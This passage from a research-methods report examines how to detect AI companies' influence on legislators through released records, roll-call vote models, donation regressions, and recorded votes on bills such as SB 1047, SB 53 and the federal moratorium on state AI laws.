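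The paper is weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the change. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so the Parliament might have reached the same result without OpenAI. TIME reported that the paper went to officials of the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, but the text TIME compared it with came from the Parliament. An investigator would need a record showing that the argument reached the Parliament's negotiators, or that OpenAI made it to them directly. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its views, which is consistent with both expertise-seeking and some forms of capture.

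The lighter duties also have a defence that doesn't depend on OpenAI. A general-purpose model can write a recipe or screen job applicants, and a law might reasonably put its strictest duties on the screening instead of on the model. However, the company that trains a model may be the only one able to fix a dangerous flaw in it. The final Act of 2024 kept the separate category but added stronger duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, so a researcher who measured OpenAI's success in June 2023 would have overestimated it.

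Released records could help more if they included officials' own notes, drafts and emails. A note from an official saying that OpenAI's paper had changed the department's position would come much closer than the paper itself to proving that the company influenced the text. A draft that changed overnight after a meeting would too, if earlier drafts showed officials firmly committed to the opposite view. An email showing that officials had reached the same conclusion before September 2022 would be evidence against that influence.

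American legislatures release less. Congress is exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act, and California's legislature can withhold letters to individual members. The RAISE negotiations are a better target because New York's freedom of information law covers the governor's office, although officials can withhold some internal discussions. A researcher could request every letter and draft the office received about the bill between June and December 2025, from both safety groups and companies. Documents that mention the release ban would be the most useful, since the public record doesn't show who asked for its removal or what Hochul's staff thought of the ban before anyone asked.

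## Recorded votes

Legislators' votes are easier to obtain than their letters because legislatures publish the votes. In a roll-call vote, the clerk records each member's choice by name, and a researcher can compare those choices with the members' donors. But a legislator who takes an AI company's money and votes as the company wants may have agreed with it all along. Researchers therefore predict how each legislator would have voted without money or lobbying, then test whether either explains the votes that differ from the prediction.

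### Estimating a legislator's position

The prediction usually comes from the legislator's other votes. In the 1980s the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known method, which places legislators along a line, typically running from left to right. Each vote has a cutpoint on the same line, where a legislator would be equally likely to vote yes or no. In a simplified version:

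*probability of voting yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(x − c)))*

Here *x* is the legislator's position, *c* is the cutpoint, and *a* measures how sharply the vote divides legislators along the line. A program searches for the positions and cutpoints that best reproduce hundreds of recorded votes.

Suppose a vote to weaken an AI safety bill has a cutpoint of 0 and an *a* of 5. A legislator at 0.2 has a 73% chance of voting yes, and one at −0.4 has a 12% chance. A yes vote from the legislator at −0.4 would be a departure from the prediction. A single departure means little, since events with a 12% chance happen fairly often. It would mean more if most of the legislators who departed in this direction had received money from companies that wanted the bill weakened.

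### What the regression can separate

To test this, researchers combine the legislators' choices in a regression:

*yes(i, j) = b × money(i, j) + position(i) + party(i) + district(i) + bill(j) + error(i, j)*

Here, *i* is a legislator and *j* is a vote. Each term except money and the error has its own weight, left out for simplicity.

| Term | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Money | Donations from groups that wanted a yes vote; *b* is the estimated effect of each extra dollar |
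| Position | The legislator's general ideology |
| Party | Loyalty to colleagues and pressure from party leaders |
| District | Voters' interests, such as the share of local jobs in technology |
| Bill | How popular the measure was with everyone |
| Error | Everything else |

To study lobbying instead, a researcher would replace the money with the number of meetings or lobbyists.

Even with these controls, *b* mixes influence with selection. A general ideology score misses narrower views, such as a former software executive's dislike of AI regulation, which could both attract AI companies' donations and determine that legislator's vote. Donors may also give after a vote to reward it, so the vote could have caused the donation.

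Controlling for ideology can cause the opposite error and hide real influence. If technology companies' money has influenced a legislator for years, it has also affected the votes used to estimate the legislator's ideology, so holding ideology constant hides part of that influence. A researcher can reduce this problem by estimating ideology from votes on other subjects, or from votes cast before the companies began donating.

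One way to remove selection is to find an *instrument*, something that changes how much money a legislator gets but has no other effect on the vote. A strong challenger, for example, makes a legislator raise more money. The researcher predicts each legislator's donations from the strength of the challenger, then replaces the real donations with the predicted ones. This only works if the challenger doesn't affect the vote directly, which is doubtful, because a legislator who might lose the next election also pays closer attention to voters.

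Researchers can also apply the difference-in-differences design to the same legislators on two similar votes. Suppose 40 members got more industry money before the second vote than before the first, and ten of them switched to the industry's side. Another 40 got the same amount both times, and four of them switched. The estimated effect of the extra money is 25% minus 10%, or 15 percentage points. Something else that changed between the votes could still explain the difference, such as a new data center in the district that brought both donations and jobs.

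### Studies of donations and votes

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003), the most cited review of this research, covers nearly 40 articles on PAC donations and votes in Congress and is sceptical that donations influence votes. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or had one in the opposite direction to that expected.

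Their table of results also supports a less sceptical reading. Among the studies that reported a count, 124 of 472 tests (26%) found a significant effect in the expected direction. If donations had no effect and the models were sound, chance would produce only about 2.5%. The four largest studies lower the overall figure, because they supplied more than half of the tests and found an effect in only 13% of them, compared with 41% in the rest. These results could reflect influence, selection that the controls missed, or journals' preference for positive findings.

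Ansolabehere and colleagues then ran their own regressions, using the US Chamber of Commerce's scores for House members from 1978 to 1994. The Chamber, a business association, picks 12 to 20 important bills in each two-year Congress and scores each member from 0 to 100 by how often they voted its way. The table shows the estimated effect of donations on that score as the controls get stricter.

| Controls | Extra $60,000 from corporate PACs | Extra $50,000 from labour PACs |
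|---|---|---|
| Party and the district's voting patterns | +1.9 points | −5.7 points |
| Party and everything constant about the district | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| Everything constant about the legislator | +0.1 | −0.7 |

A change in the party of the district's representative, by comparison, moved the score by more than 30 points. When legislators were compared only with themselves, the effect of money was too small to distinguish from zero. Estimates using instruments, which included close races and seats on powerful committees, led to the same conclusion. Committee seats would be a poor instrument for AI bills because members of Energy and Commerce, one of the two committees used, work on AI legislation and may form views about it there.

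*A Meta‐Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting* (Roscoe and Jenkins, 2005) reached a different conclusion from much the same literature. It pooled more than 350 tests from over 30 studies and analysed how the researchers' choices affected the results. An effect was less likely to appear in models that controlled for ideology or included more than one kind of donation. After allowing for such choices, it concluded that donations affected about one-third of roll-call votes. But researchers tend to study votes where they suspect that money mattered, so the share among all votes is probably lower.

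Thomas Stratmann, the economist who studied the timing of farm groups' donations, found stronger effects by comparing the same legislators over time. *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?* (Stratmann 2002) examined two House votes, in 1991 and 1998, on repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, the Depression-era law separating ordinary banking from investment banking. Legislators whose donations changed between the votes tended to change their votes to match. Donations from rival interest groups partly cancelled each other out, and junior members responded more than senior ones. Ansolabehere and colleagues counted six tests in the paper, all of them statistically significant.

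Bronars and Lott (1997) had already used the same idea to study legislators in their last term. Members who are about to retire no longer need campaign money, so their votes should change if donors had been buying them and stay the same if donors had simply been supporting people who agreed with them. Only five of the paper's 50 tests showed a significant effect of money.

But a retiring legislator may still want something from a donor. The Roosevelt Institute's *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017) describes votes on weakening the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation. House members who left at the end of 2014 were much more likely than others to break with their party and side with the banks, perhaps because some hoped for jobs in finance. Many of the Democrats who voted the industry's way had received $200,000 to $300,000 from finance, which raised the odds of switching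 by 25% to 40%.

### Why the results differ

Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*, suggest that much of the disagreement among studies comes from how broad a question each one tests. Studies that relate all business donations to a general score for pro-business voting find little effect once they compare the same legislator over time, while studies of one industry's donations and one narrow issue tend to find an effect.

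Some of this gap could come from averaging alone. If a donation changes a member's vote on one of the 16 bills in a Chamber of Commerce score, the donor gets the vote it wanted, but the member's score moves by about six points. If this happens to one member in 20, the average score moves by only 0.3 points.

Grier and colleagues studied two House votes on amendments to cut back federal protection for sugar growers. The first amendment failed by 206 to 221 in 2013, and a similar one failed by 137 to 278 in 2018. Between the two votes, the sugar industry raised its donations to House members by more than half. Among the 93 districts whose vote changed, the estimated probability of voting for reform was about 75% with no sugar money and about 20% with $15,500.

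That is a large effect for a small sum, but it may still partly reflect selection. In 32 of the districts, a member who had voted for reform left and a successor voted against it. Sugar donations there rose by around 300%. The growers may have persuaded the successors, or may have donated to them because they already agreed.

The members who served throughout are a better test. Of the 53 who switched sides, 47 moved towards the industry's position. The industry's donations to those 47 rose by about two-thirds, not much more than the increase for House members generally. Because nearly all the switchers moved the same way, anything else that made reform less popular by 2018 could look like an effect of money unless the model controls for the year.

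The sugar industry also had almost no organised opposition. Grier and colleagues report that it gave House members $5.2 million in 2018, while the three largest candy companies, which would benefit from cheaper sugar, gave $152,900. In a written statement published by the Campaign Legal Center, Stratmann estimated that the industry would have lost an earlier vote 203 to 210 without donations, instead of winning it 267 to 146. AI has rich donors on both sides and voters who have begun to pay attention, so an effect this large is less likely.

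*Either with Us or Against Us* found that members of Congress were more likely to side with a company whose donations favoured their party, even if it had given nothing to them personally. This party effect was larger than the effect on direct recipients. A regression that compares recipients with other members of the same party would leave out most of the party effect.

Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski (2019), in *Vote Buying in the US Congress*, looked at the margins of two decades of House votes. A donor who needs a bill to pass has no reason to pay for more votes than necessary, so bills backed by such donors should often pass by a few votes and rarely fail by a few. They found this pattern and linked the narrow wins to well-timed donations. But party leaders could produce the same pattern, because they too would stop persuading members once they had enough votes.

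### Votes on AI bills

For most of these methods, AI bills have supplied very little data. The table lists recorded votes on three of the main measures.

| Vote | Result | Share on the losing side | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Senate, 2025 | 37–0 | 0% | No disagreement |
| Removing the moratorium on state AI laws, US Senate, July 2025 | 99–1 | 1% | Its supporters voted to remove it |
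| SB 1047, California Senate, May 2024 | 32–1 | 3% | One opponent |
| SB 1047, California Senate, August 2024 | 30–9 | 23% | Few opponents |
| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 2024 | 48–16 | 25% | 16 members didn't vote |
| Removing the moratorium, US House committee, May 2025 | 24–29 | 45% | Apparently a party-line vote |
| Budget bill containing the moratorium, US House, May 2025 | 215–214 | 50% | AI was a tiny part of the bill |

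A regression can't explain a unanimous vote. With money as the only explanation, the estimated effect is:

*b = covariance of money and vote ÷ variance of money*

Covariance measures whether members who received more money than average were also more likely than average to vote yes. All 37 senators who voted on SB 53 voted yes, so none differed from the average vote, and the covariance and *b* are both zero regardless of who received the donations. They would be zero if money had no effect, if money had changed all 37 votes, or if companies had already got what they wanted and nobody had reason left to object. Poole and Rosenthal's method normally drops votes with less than 2.5% on the losing side because it can't place their cutpoints.

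The 37–0 vote is also limited as evidence because it took place before California's working group published its final report and before Wiener added the duty to publish safety plans. The senators had not yet voted on the parts of SB 53 that matter most to frontier developers.

The US Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws is also a poor guide to senators' opinions. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for years. Senator Ted Cruz, its leading advocate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Four months later, Republican lawmakers were again looking for ways to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

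Close votes can be just as uninformative. In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29–24 against an amendment to remove the moratorium (Privacy Daily, *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*, 2025), then 29–24 to approve the section containing it (Axios, 2025). The identical splits are what one would expect if everyone voted with their party. In that case the party term would explain every vote and leave nothing for money to explain, even if donors had influenced a whole party's position.

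The House then passed the moratorium by one vote, but only as part of a huge tax and spending bill, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted yes, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have opposed it, so it would be wrong to count her as a supporter of preemption.

No comparable floor vote on preemption followed in the first eight months of 2026. In September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that Congress was still debating AI regulation and that no vote was expected soon. In June, the House Science Committee voted on ten less contentious AI bills. It approved one, the LIFT AI Act, by 34–1, according to the House Science Committee Republicans.

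The votes on SB 1047 are the most useful because they were divided but did not follow party lines exactly. The Senate also voted on the bill twice, and opposition grew from one senator in May to nine in August, although the August amendments had met some of the industry's objections. The companies' campaign may have persuaded the new opponents, or the members of Congress who criticised the bill may have done so. Eight additional votes are too few for a regression to distinguish these explanations.

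### Decisions without a recorded vote

Most bills never reach a floor vote. Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, collected about a million state bills and found that, on average, 41% reached the floor. The figure was about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas but under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts. In Congress it was about 13%. A company that persuades a committee chair to hold a bill can defeat it without any vote for researchers to study.

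California's appropriations committees decide on hundreds of costly bills at a time through a process called the suspense file. The chair announces which bills will go forward, and the rest fail without a separate recorded vote on each. SB 1047 went through this process in August 2024, when the committee approved it with some of the changes Anthropic had requested. If the committee had blocked the bill, there would have been no floor votes in August to analyse.

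Leaders who control the agenda decide which divided votes take place. They tend to schedule bills they expect to pass, so the votes researchers can see are not a random sample of the disagreements in a legislature.

A committee can act in public without recording who was on each side. At its June 2026 meeting, the House Science Committee used a voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" together, to approve a replacement text for a bill on reporting AI flaws. Obernolte withdrew one of his amendments to another bill before any vote, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*.

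By the time of a floor vote, legislators have usually settled what the bill will say. Good Authority's *How money talks in state legislatures* argues that studies of votes fail to find influence partly for this reason. SB 53, for example, had been narrowed by many changes before the vote. A senator could have weakened the bill in private and then voted for it, and a regression would count that senator as a supporter of regulation.

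California legislators can also oppose a bill by not voting. A bill needs 41 yes votes in the 80-member Assembly, however many members take part, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, and the opposition is easier to deny later. On SB 1047, opponents made up 25% of those who voted, but if all 16 non-voters were also against the bill, opponents made up 40% of the Assembly. Some non-voters may have been ill or away, which a researcher could check by looking at whether they voted on other bills that day.

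Even the vote totals need checking. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the result as 49–15 instead of 48–16, probably because Assembly members can change their votes later the same day if the outcome stays the same. A similar release after the final Senate vote gave 29–9 instead of 30–9. A switch like the one in the Assembly could noticeably alter the results of so small a study if it involved a member with AI donors.

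Finally, the governor can make these votes irrelevant with a veto. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so a company that wanted to stop the bill needed to persuade only him. Legislators who expected a veto could also have voted yes to please supporters of regulation. The Assembly's 48 votes for the bill were six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

### A better design

A better study would follow each legislator across several AI bills and use more than floor votes. It would rank sponsoring a bill, voting yes, not voting and voting no in that order, from support to opposition. Co-sponsorship shows who supported a bill that later passed unanimously, or that never got a vote. Votes in committee and on amendments show what legislators thought of particular clauses before the text was settled.

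The researcher would first record what each donor wanted from each bill. Anthropic supported SB 53, for example, while OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047. The same legislator can then have more money on the side of one bill and more against another, even if no new donations arrive. The regression becomes:

*support(i, j) = b × net money(i, j) + legislator(i) + bill(j) + party on that bill + error(i, j)*

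Net money is the total from donors who wanted the bill minus the total from those who didn't. The legislator term removes everything constant about a member, including a general preference for regulation. The party term removes party-line voting on each bill, so a researcher should also report the results without that term, in case donors influenced the whole party.

The same design can test all three accusations of capture. To test whether industry weakens safety bills, the researcher would look at money from companies that opposed a clause. To test whether leading developers use bills against rivals, the researcher would look at votes on exemptions for smaller companies. To test whether safety-minded donors steer legislators, the researcher would look at money from those donors and the groups they fund.

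The main obstacle is the number of votes. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many individual choices the study would need:

*choices in each group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²*

Here *p* is the share of legislators who vote a donor's way without the money, and *q* is the share who do so with it. The figure 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The table assumes that half the legislators would have voted the donor's way anyway, that half received the money, and that only a quarter of a chamber is undecided enough to be persuaded. A quarter is 20 members of the California Assembly or about 109 of the US House.

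| Effect of the money | Choices needed in total | Divided votes in the Assembly | Divided votes in the US House |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 180 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 percentage points | 770 | 38 | 7 |
| 5 percentage points | 3,100 | 156 | 29 |

These numbers are optimistic because a legislator tends to vote similarly on related bills, so ten votes by one person provide less information than one vote each by ten people. If this halved the information, detecting a 10-point effect in the Assembly would take about 77 divided votes. Committee votes would help less than floor votes because a 15-member committee might have only four persuadable members.

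No single state has held anywhere near that many divided votes on AI safety, so researchers would have to combine states, which is laborious but possible. *The Effects of Campaign Contributions on State Legislators* (Hoffman 2005) used donations to 4,000 legislators in 22 states. Colorado would be a good place to start because most of its bills reach the floor and its lobbyists have to report their clients' positions.

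The researcher should also run the regression on votes in which the AI donors had no interest, such as those on farm subsidies. If money from AI companies predicted those votes equally well, the correlation would reflect the kind of legislators the companies chose to support rather than an effect of the money.
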